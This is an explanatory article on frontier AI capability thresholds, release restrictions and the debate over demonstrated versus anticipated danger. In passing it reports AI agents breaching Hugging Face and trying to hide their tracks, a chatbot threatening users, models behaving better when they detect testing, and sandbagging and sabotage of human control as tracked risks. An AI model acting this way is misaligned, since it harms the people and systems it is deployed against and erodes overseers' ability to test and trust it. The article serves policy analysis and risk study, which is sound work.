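# Capability thresholds as triggers for restricting AI releases

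## What a capability threshold is and what it triggers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards, limit who may use the model, or withhold it. The ability might be breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help, or guiding someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight state conditions under which the company would halt its development plans.

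Anthropic put the first of these policies into effect in September 2023. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below them. Later in 2024 Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, popularised the name "if-then commitments" for the general pattern, in which a developer must have safeguards Y in place if a model can do X, and must wait if Y is not ready. These commitments appeal partly because people who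 disagree about when, or whether, a model will be able to do X can still agree on what to do if one can. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their policies several times since, and OpenAI published a second version in April 2025. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of its promise to pause in February 2026.

### From a feared harm to a release decision

A capability threshold is one step in the reasoning from a feared harm to a decision about a release. Cyberattacks are a good example because OpenAI has already had to apply its highest level in that domain.

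Developers derive a capability threshold from the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A criminal group that wanted to do damage on that scale by shutting down several power grids would today be held back mostly by a lack of skill. It would need people who can find flaws the operators don't know about and turn each one into a working attack, and such people are rare and work slowly. An AI model that could do their work would remove that obstacle, so this is the ability to watch for. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the same approach. Its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then set the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for one of them.

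Some worrying abilities have no threshold. OpenAI includes an ability in its main scheme only if the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or irremediable. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places several abilities that don't meet these criteria in a separate category for further research, including autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Because the harm must be measurable, an ability that nobody can yet test well doesn't trigger anything automatically.

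The next step is a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. To test for cyberattack capability, testers can put the model in a sealed-off copy of a network and see how far it gets. To test how much the model would help a human attacker, they measure uplift, which is how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. Testers need to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because real attackers will. Google DeepMind therefore tries to give the model extra software tools and computing time during testing. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the actual capability threshold, because a model could otherwise cross that threshold between full assessments.

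OpenAI then compares the results with two levels. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is at High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical. It can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws the defenders do not know about) of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A High model would help the criminal group's skilled attackers do more of what they can already do, while a Critical model would let the group attack without them.

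The capability level determines the safeguards. OpenAI must secure a model at the High level before deploying it, and a model at the Critical level while still developing it, because a system that can attack hardened targets unaided is dangerous inside the laboratory too. For some time, it was unclear what the second requirement meant in practice. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and the question stayed theoretical until the summer of 2026.

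At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. Tests are often inconclusive, so the developer's default assumption matters. Under a rule-out standard, the developer treats a model as dangerous until tests can show that it isn't. OpenAI did this on August 7, 2026, when it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold and immediately tightened its controls. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

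Each step in this chain is an inference that can be wrong even if the others are right. A model may break into a test network but fail against a real one whose staff notice the intrusion. Testers may miss an ability that a patient attacker later finds. A model may also have the full ability but add little harm, because few people want to use it that way or because defenders fixed the flaws first.

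### Ability, risk and computing power

A risk threshold limits harm directly by capping its likelihood and severity. One might require, for instance, that a release not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing some stated sum by more than a stated amount. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in 2024 and found risk thresholds more principled but much harder to evaluate reliably. A developer can test in-house whether a model writes exploits. To estimate the resulting risk, it would also have to know how many people would misuse the model, how skilled they are, how fast defenders patch and how often safeguards fail. Koessler and her colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

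Developers mostly took the second half of that advice. None of the three puts a number on acceptable risk in its thresholds, but developers still judge risk at the end of the process. Google DeepMind calls its capability levels one component of a wider decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits the company to regular Risk Reports, which assess the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Crossing a threshold thus leads to an assessment of risk, and the developer's decision depends on that assessment.

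A training-compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Anyone with the developer's records can check this figure, even before training ends, which makes it useful for deciding whom a law covers. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better methods yield more ability from the same compute, and the total doesn't show whether a model is good at virology or poetry.

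OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, suggests shared industry thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show, above all, that people can still monitor the model. Perplexity tracks general ability, so the limit would apply before anyone had identified a particular dangerous skill. It would also share some of the bluntness of a compute limit.

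### The current thresholds side by side

The table paraphrases the levels for three domains. OpenAI's levels come from its 2025 framework. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but in September it was still applying the framework's Critical level to Astra.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
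|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | *High:* removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. *Critical:* builds zero-day exploits across many hardened critical systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a broad goal alone. | No cyber threshold in its table. | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. |
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | *High:* gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. *Critical:* lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help. | *Non-novel:* significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential. *Novel:* stands in for the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to create new ones. | *Tracked level:* uplift to actors with low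 to medium resources creates a material risk of significant harm. *Critical level:* the uplift adds expected harm at severe scale. (Both also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.) |
| **AI research** | *High:* worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. *Critical:* fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024. | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible main cause. | *Acceleration:* use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. *Automation:* can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly equal cost. |

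The most visible gap is in the first row, where Anthropic's table has no level for cyberattack, the domain in which OpenAI has designated a model Critical. Anthropic also has a row, omitted above, for misaligned systems (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in positions where they could carry out sabotage. Google DeepMind has a comparable level for models stealthy enough that the company cannot rule out their undermining human control.

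The entries also differ in kind. OpenAI's cyber levels describe things a model does, which a tester can try to observe. Google DeepMind's cyber level depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which somebody has to estimate because no test of a model can measure it. Including this risk judgement in a capability threshold may make the threshold better targeted, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to check.

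AI research is also hard to set thresholds for because companies are partly trying to detect a change in the pace of the whole field, which shows only once it is under way. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires that a model *has been* used to speed up progress. Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling of the pace that it either observes or expects, compared with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. In its example, if effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow about 81-fold at double the pace, which is two years' growth in one. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes, and conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

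Developers also choose a baseline for measuring uplift. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example is a world with only the best models of 2023, and OpenAI's biological High level compares the model with the tools of 2021. These baselines stay fixed as newer products are released, so a model can cross a threshold even if a rival's product already offers the same help. Marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible, does account for rival products, but it is considered at a later stage. Google DeepMind says that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards.

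Setting a threshold in advance also commits developers to less than it did in 2023. Anthropic at first specified the evaluations beforehand, along with lists of controls for each "AI Safety Level". In 2024 it replaced the prescribed evaluations with a requirement to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough from the threshold. It now considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Google DeepMind may likewise choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold. This flexibility is reasonable because tests and attacks change every few months, but it leaves the required response much less firmly defined than the capability that triggers it, and much depends on who judges the argument.

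### What a developer can restrict

The mildest restriction keeps the model on general sale but limits what it will do. The developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, uses separate programs called classifiers to block suspect questions and answers, monitors use and closes abusive accounts. Anthropic's standing protections against chemical and biological misuse work this way, with exemptions for trusted users. These restrictions also affect legitimate users. OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said Astra's extra measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

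Restricted release goes further by limiting access to the model, or to its most dangerous functions, to vetted users. It particularly suits cyber capabilities because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, and a developer can try to serve defenders first. OpenAI planned to release Astra to a limited group first.

A developer can also withhold the model from the public altogether. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does not stop the model from causing damage before release, so developers also restrict internal use. The OpenAI system that breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI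 models, in July 2026 was unreleased. OpenAI suspended internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

The most severe step is to stop or postpone training a more capable model. Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November 2026 to January 2027 but continued smaller research projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. He said the company had raised the standards it must meet before training, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". These are the companies'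 own accounts of their motives and losses.

Nearly all of these measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. When customers use a model through the company's servers, the company can quickly add a classifier, ban a user or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter the model on their own machines. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing the weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. The developer also cannot recall the copies. A company that sells access can later correct a mistaken judgement that a model is safe, but one that publishes weights has to be right at release, both about the abilities its testers found and about those that users will draw out later with better tools. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, so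 the frameworks pair thresholds with security standards. Google DeepMind may still release a model's weights above a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### The two disputes

One disagreement is over whether a danger must be demonstrated before a release is restricted. A demonstrated danger is one that measurement, experiment or an actual incident has shown. An anticipated danger is one that people infer from trends, theory or incomplete tests, and critics call it speculative. If restrictions must wait for demonstration, some will come after the harm, or after the model's weights are already circulating and can't be recalled. If anticipated dangers are enough, developers will keep useful tools from people because of fears that may never come true, and a standard that requires ruling a danger out can keep a restriction in place for as long as tests are inconclusive.

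Unilateral restraint is one developer's decision to delay, limit or withhold a model without assurance that others will do the same. Its effect depends partly on lead time, the interval between one developer reaching a capability and others reaching it. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and OpenAI complains of making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards. Anthropic has gone further and adopted competitor clauses, which make some of its commitments depend on what rivals do. If a rival will offer the same capability within months, the developer that holds back may have given the world some time to prepare, or may only have lost customers to a less careful company.

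## The case for restricting only on demonstrated danger

The case for waiting until someone has demonstrated a danger starts from the fact that a restriction on an AI model has drawbacks from the day it begins, while the harm it guards against may never come. The best-known defenders of this position, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, agree that people will misuse AI. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification when it rests on harm that nobody has yet seen. On this view, whoever wants to hold a model back should first show that its release would add harm. An experiment that showed uplift would count as proof, even if no catastrophe had occurred.

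Restricting a model's release prevents some useful work. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that some research needs a model's weights, and some needs a model without safety filters, such as simulations of human behaviour that include toxic speech. Restriction also concentrates power, because the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for everyone who uses it. And it can keep models from people defending against attacks. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic against the OpenAI agents that broke into it in July 2026, and turned to Chinese models instead. Frustrated by this, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and organisations to develop open security tools. A supporter of restricted release could answer that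 developers should vet users like Hugging Face in advance, though a company that had not been vetted would have little time to apply once under attack.

### What a release adds

Kapoor and 24 colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. They adapted the steps from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. A few of the group came from organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The framework was meant for open-weight models, but most of its questions suit any release. The group's worked examples include the use of AI to find flaws in software.

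The analyst first defines the threat by stating who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states would use a model to automate the search for exploitable flaws. Writing malicious software is a different threat and needs its own analysis, though researchers often lump the two together as "cyber risk".

The analyst next considers the risk that exists without the model. Attackers already have an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers have also long had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program masses of malformed input until something breaks. The analyst then lists the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't open the whole system, run the same search tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.

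The analyst waits until this point to ask what the release would add. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had managed to automate this search with open models. It was also unclear whether keeping a model closed would help much, since an attacker's request to find a flaw can look just like one from the software's owner. In the fifth step, the analyst asks how easily defenders could respond to whatever the release adds. Language models had already extended the coverage of one popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

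The last step is to write down the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Given these assumptions, they judged the added risk to be low. They also checked seven published studies of different kinds of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete analyses. The gaps didn't make those studies wrong, but none of the six could show on its own that open models had added risk.

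The same steps give a less comfortable answer in 2026, because fuzzers are no longer a good stand-in for what models can do. Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws that had gone undetected for decades, one of them for 27 years, in code that people had run millions of automated tests on. This account comes from ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, an interview with two former US officials, one of whom advises Anthropic.

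The evidence of added harm is harder to interpret. In October 2026, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that a second team then found one of them with a prompt that did little more than ask a frontier model for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Amazon reported that attackers had begun exploiting a flaw at least four days before its disclosure. But Mowshowitz's account does not establish that those attackers used a model, and the researchers who did use one helped get the flaw fixed.

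Joshua Saxe, who was Meta's technical lead for AI security, argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has so far favoured defenders by helping them fix bugs en masse and monitor networks better. He also expects states to turn open-weight models into powerful cyberweapons by training them further. The 2024 finding of low added risk therefore can't be assumed to still hold, because it depended on a stable balance between attack and defence, which is now in doubt. The 2024 analysis stated this assumption explicitly, so readers can see which part of it may be out of date.

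### A baseline that rises with each release

The marginal risk of an open model depends on what it is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting held at Columbia, mentions two possible baselines, closed models and the technologies that existed before. If "before" means the day before release, both baselines rise over time, because each new model adds to what already exists.

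Suppose a rule allows any release that raises expected yearly harm by less than 10% over what existing tools and models make possible. If each new model raises it by 9%, every release complies, yet expected harm almost doubles after eight releases (1.09^8 ≈ 1.99) and almost quadruples after sixteen. This can happen quickly when several companies are releasing models, since each can use the others' latest products as its baseline.

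A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's biological threshold, accounts for risk that accumulates across releases. But where a rival already offers the same help, restricting a model may deprive legitimate users of it without making anyone safer. The framework from Kapoor and colleagues allows hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo. A company deciding whether to publish one model needs the status quo baseline to see what its own release would change, while a government, or an industry agreeing on common limits, has to consider the total risk.

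Defenders of marginal analysis can reply that the example ignores improvements in defence. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, that anyone could download them, and that they became mainly defensive tools because defenders had them too. If defenders fix flaws as fast as new tools expose them, the harm need not compound.

That is a good reply for companies that patch quickly. But Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended. They also say that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Someone has to measure separately whether defences are keeping pace across the whole series of releases. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is not a complete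 guide to releasing models, since it provides no way to weigh added risk against benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

### Producing the evidence

If restrictions need evidence, a developer or government could put them off forever by never looking for any. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, addresses this problem by arguing that policy should both follow evidence and help produce it. Where experts disagree about a category of risk, the paper argues, policymakers should treat the disagreement as a reason to get evidence faster. Several of its twenty authors had also worked on the marginal-risk framework.

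They also want policymakers to say what counts as evidence. Beckwith (2025), in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a press summary of the paper, notes that the standard for credible evidence differs across areas of AI policy. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* asks policymakers to help form a scientific consensus that would also record where knowledge is uncertain or immature. It gives the international report on AI safety, written by almost 100 experts, as a starting point.

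Critics sometimes underestimate how much this position allows a government to do. A government can require developers to disclose what they know, have outsiders audit them, and protect independent safety researchers from legal threats, all without keeping any model off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency, auditing and such protections among the measures that both sides support. The argument does not settle how to treat a model while the studies are still running, a difficulty that supporters of earlier restrictions call the evidence dilemma.

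The demand for evidence also applies to what companies claim about their own models. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) pointed out that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. They still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for long periods largely unaided, and they called for independent evaluators to run such tests properly. A company's announcement that its model is too dangerous to release deserves the same scrutiny, because outsiders usually can't check it and it also advertises the product.

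### GPT-2

The suspicion that warnings about AI also serve as advertising goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media.

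It then released the model in stages, publishing a version with 355 million parameters in May and later versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. OpenAI and outside partners studied the risks during the nine-month process. The report found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI gave this as one reason for publishing the two largest versions, along with what it had learned about beneficial uses and its discussions with other researchers about responsible publication norms.

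Sceptics point to GPT-2, whose feared dangers did not appear. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said after the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's account of it belonged to "the same messaging campaign that began with the announcement of GPT-2". In Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, he argues that the company talks about danger to suggest that its technology is powerful and deserves investment and privileged treatment from regulators. However, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that although GPT-2's staged release caused debate, some researchers still recommend the tactic because the time between stages allows for monitoring and research into potential harms.

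The episode can't settle the argument. For most of the nine months the public did not have the largest model, so the lack of misuse might mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the delay worked. It may also mean only that GPT-2 wasn't very good, in which case we can infer little from it about stronger models.

As a way of making decisions, though, OpenAI's staged release offers support to both sides. OpenAI restricted the model because it anticipated danger, then looked for evidence of actual danger and lifted the restriction when it found little. This procedure depends on the smaller versions being a fair guide to the larger ones, and on the developer keeping control of the weights between stages. Stability AI lost that control in 2022, when someone leaked the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, twelve days after the company offered it as a hosted service and before it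 had published them.

### When the evidence comes too late

Image generators are also the hardest case for the rule that restrictions must wait for demonstrated danger. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to sexualised images that people make of others without their consent, as well as to software flaws. They found that open models added considerable risk for such images by letting users with little skill make them of specific people. They had clear evidence because people had already been harmed.

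By then, restricting the models could no longer do much. Many of them run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping their spread was generally not feasible. They recommended cracking down on versions tailored to make such images and having platforms take the images down, but they still expected misuse of the existing models to continue. The evidence standard had worked as intended, but it was met too late for withholding the weights to help.

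One reply is that tests before release can demonstrate danger, so nobody has to be harmed first. This works where a test resembles the harm closely enough, so it depends on the quality of capability evaluations. It works less well for abilities that appear only after users train the published weights further. A second reply, which Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize most, is that waiting would do little damage if society could absorb the harm.

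### Resilience in place of prevention

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet, according to the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, notes that they oppose safety laws they regard as overly aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but not laws on the harms of current systems. Thompson disagrees with them about risk. He thinks AI is abnormal because dangerous abilities emerge that even its developers did not foresee, and he concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

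Kapoor and Narayanan reply to him partly by arguing that such powers would have to expand. Controls on nuclear weapons were expensive but enforceable to a degree, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and others can match a leading model within months. A government determined to keep a capability out of reach would therefore have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit paid access too. Kapoor and Narayanan ask those who favour restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

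They also point to earlier scares. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They acknowledge that some of the history counts against them, since Americans accepted a larger surveillance apparatus after terrorists took up dynamite.

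People who favour restricting only on demonstrated danger would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For cyberattacks, this includes using AI to help test the systems of hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies, and rewarding people who report flaws in those systems. For biological weapons, it includes better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and tracking of dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not an attacker used AI, even after someone has published a model's weights.

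Many institutions have to build these defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on this underwhelming. A model released today faces only the defences that already exist. They accept that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run", and that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also object mainly to government power. A developer that limits its own model is still acting on a forecast and burdening innocent users, but it doesn't bypass any democratic process, so their objection to it is weaker.

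By September 2026 models had attacked real systems, and the two authors revised some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed how uneven its progress is. They now think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, and they call for urgent action even though they are not certain this will happen.

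That is a call to act on an anticipated danger. They propose legal liability for what a company's agents do, investment in ways to contain agents that misbehave, standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and stronger defences. They and their critics therefore disagree less about whether a forecast can justify any action than about whether it can justify withholding a model.

They also argue that the attacks support their "continuity hypothesis", the idea that problems become visible while they are still small. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. This is real evidence for the hypothesis, but it comes from agents that OpenAI was running itself, so the company could investigate them and tighten its controls. The developer of an open-weight model normally can't see what people do with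 it on their own machines, so developers are least likely to get early warnings about the models they cannot recall.

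## The case for restricting before danger is demonstrated

People who want to restrict models earlier worry mostly that evidence of danger will arrive too late to act on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI models improve from month to month, but evidence about the harm they do takes much longer to collect and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to a real danger. Developers face the same choice when deciding what to do with their own models.

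More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. Kapoor was in its writing group and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. They may not agree with all of it, but their involvement suggests that both sides of the debate recognize the dilemma. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to restrict unnecessarily or too late.

### Why the evidence comes late

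Biological weapons show how hard it can be to demonstrate danger. The most direct way to measure uplift would be to ask volunteers to make a weapon, some with a model and some with only the internet, but this might break national security laws or the treaties against such weapons. Researchers usually set harmless tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and then have to guess how far the results apply to weapons. Most early uplift studies found little or no effect, but Bengio and colleagues note that these studies were small and that better models soon made them out of date. Newer models also distinguish more often between a test and real use, so a model may behave better in testing than it will after release.

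This makes a lack of evidence of harm less reassuring for an AI model than for a drug that has been through clinical trials, though it doesn't show that any model is dangerous.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the evidence is skewed as well as slow. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and a record of success can mislead them about unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the people who produce the evidence. According to the paper, an earlier essay by Bommasani and others that called for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five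 of its seventeen authors. A note added later said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

They also compare today's demands for evidence with earlier ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy made similar arguments in 1990. These comparisons prove less than they seem to, because the harm from tobacco and fossil fuels was real. The scares over encryption and GPT-2 would support waiting for evidence. A demand for proof can also be reasonable even if the people making it have something to gain.

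The argument about incentives is stronger. Companies hold most of the evidence of danger, so requiring that evidence before restricting a release rewards them for not looking for it. A high standard of proof can therefore reduce how much evidence is gathered or recorded. Lawyers already advise engineers not to put worries about a product in writing, because an opposing lawyer might later show the document to a jury.

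Casper and colleagues distinguish "process" rules, which govern how developers go about their work, from "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. They say thin evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, and they propose fifteen, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. But they accept that thin evidence can also be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. Keeping a model off the market is a substantive restriction, so anyone who wants to do that before a danger is clear needs a further argument about how much there is to lose.

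### How small a chance is enough

A simple rule from decision theory makes the comparison explicit. Call the cost of a restriction C. This includes blocked users, delayed research and lost sales, and people pay it whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Call the harm that the restriction would prevent L, which occurs only if the model is dangerous. If the probability of that is p, releasing the model without the restriction has an expected cost of p × L, while restricting it costs C. It is better to restrict when p × L is greater than C, which means when

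p > C / L.

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. If C is 1 and L is 100, the bar is 1%. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous. The developer's test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones, and the model passes. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would wrongly clear 10 of them. It would also clear 760 of the 950 safe ones. So 10 of the 770 models that pass would be dangerous, or about 1.3%. That is still above the bar, so the developer should restrict the model even though it passed.

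If the model had failed, the chance of danger would have risen to about 17% (40 out of 230). The developer would restrict the model either way, so this test can't affect the decision.

The answer changes easily, however, as the next table shows. Each row keeps the original figures except for the ones it mentions.

| Assumption | Bar (C/L) | Chance of danger after a clean test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
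| Original figures | 1% | 1.3% | Restrict |
| L is 50 | 2% | 1.3% | Release |
| Prior belief is 3% | 1% | 0.8% | Release |
| Test catches 95% of dangerous models | 1% | 0.3% | Release |
| L is 1,000 and prior belief is 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.13% | Restrict |

Two developers who agree about the test and its result can therefore reach opposite decisions because one started at 5% and the other at 3%, a difference nobody can measure. The last row shows a worse problem. A developer who thinks the danger very unlikely still has to restrict the model if the imagined harm, L, is large enough, so someone determined to restrict a model can always justify it by raising L.

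Critics' main objection to acting on forecasts is that there are no past data against which to calibrate them. In a passage from their book *AI Snake Oil* that Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor write that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) is "not meaningful" for this reason.

The usual reply is that a company can't avoid the problem by declining to estimate the chance of danger. If it releases a model after a clean test, it is acting as if the remaining chance is below C/L, even if nobody has written down a number. That is true, but it doesn't make the guess more reliable. The rule is more convincing where the guesses have some support, as they do for pathogens, than for a catastrophe that nobody can describe. Past epidemics give an idea of how much harm a released pathogen could do, and capability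 evaluations give at least some indication of whether a model could help someone make one.

C and L also depend on the restriction. With the original figures, adding a filter (C = 0.1) is worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 0.1%, but withholding the model (C = 5) is worthwhile only above 5%. A clean test leaves a 1.3% chance of danger, so the developer should add the filter and release the model. L must also exclude harm that would happen anyway, for the same reason that critics ask about marginal risk. If a rival's model would cause half the harm regardless, L falls to 50, and the developer in the original example should release its model after all.

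### The rule-out standard in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each used a rule-out standard to decide what to do with a model that might have been able to help novices make biological weapons.

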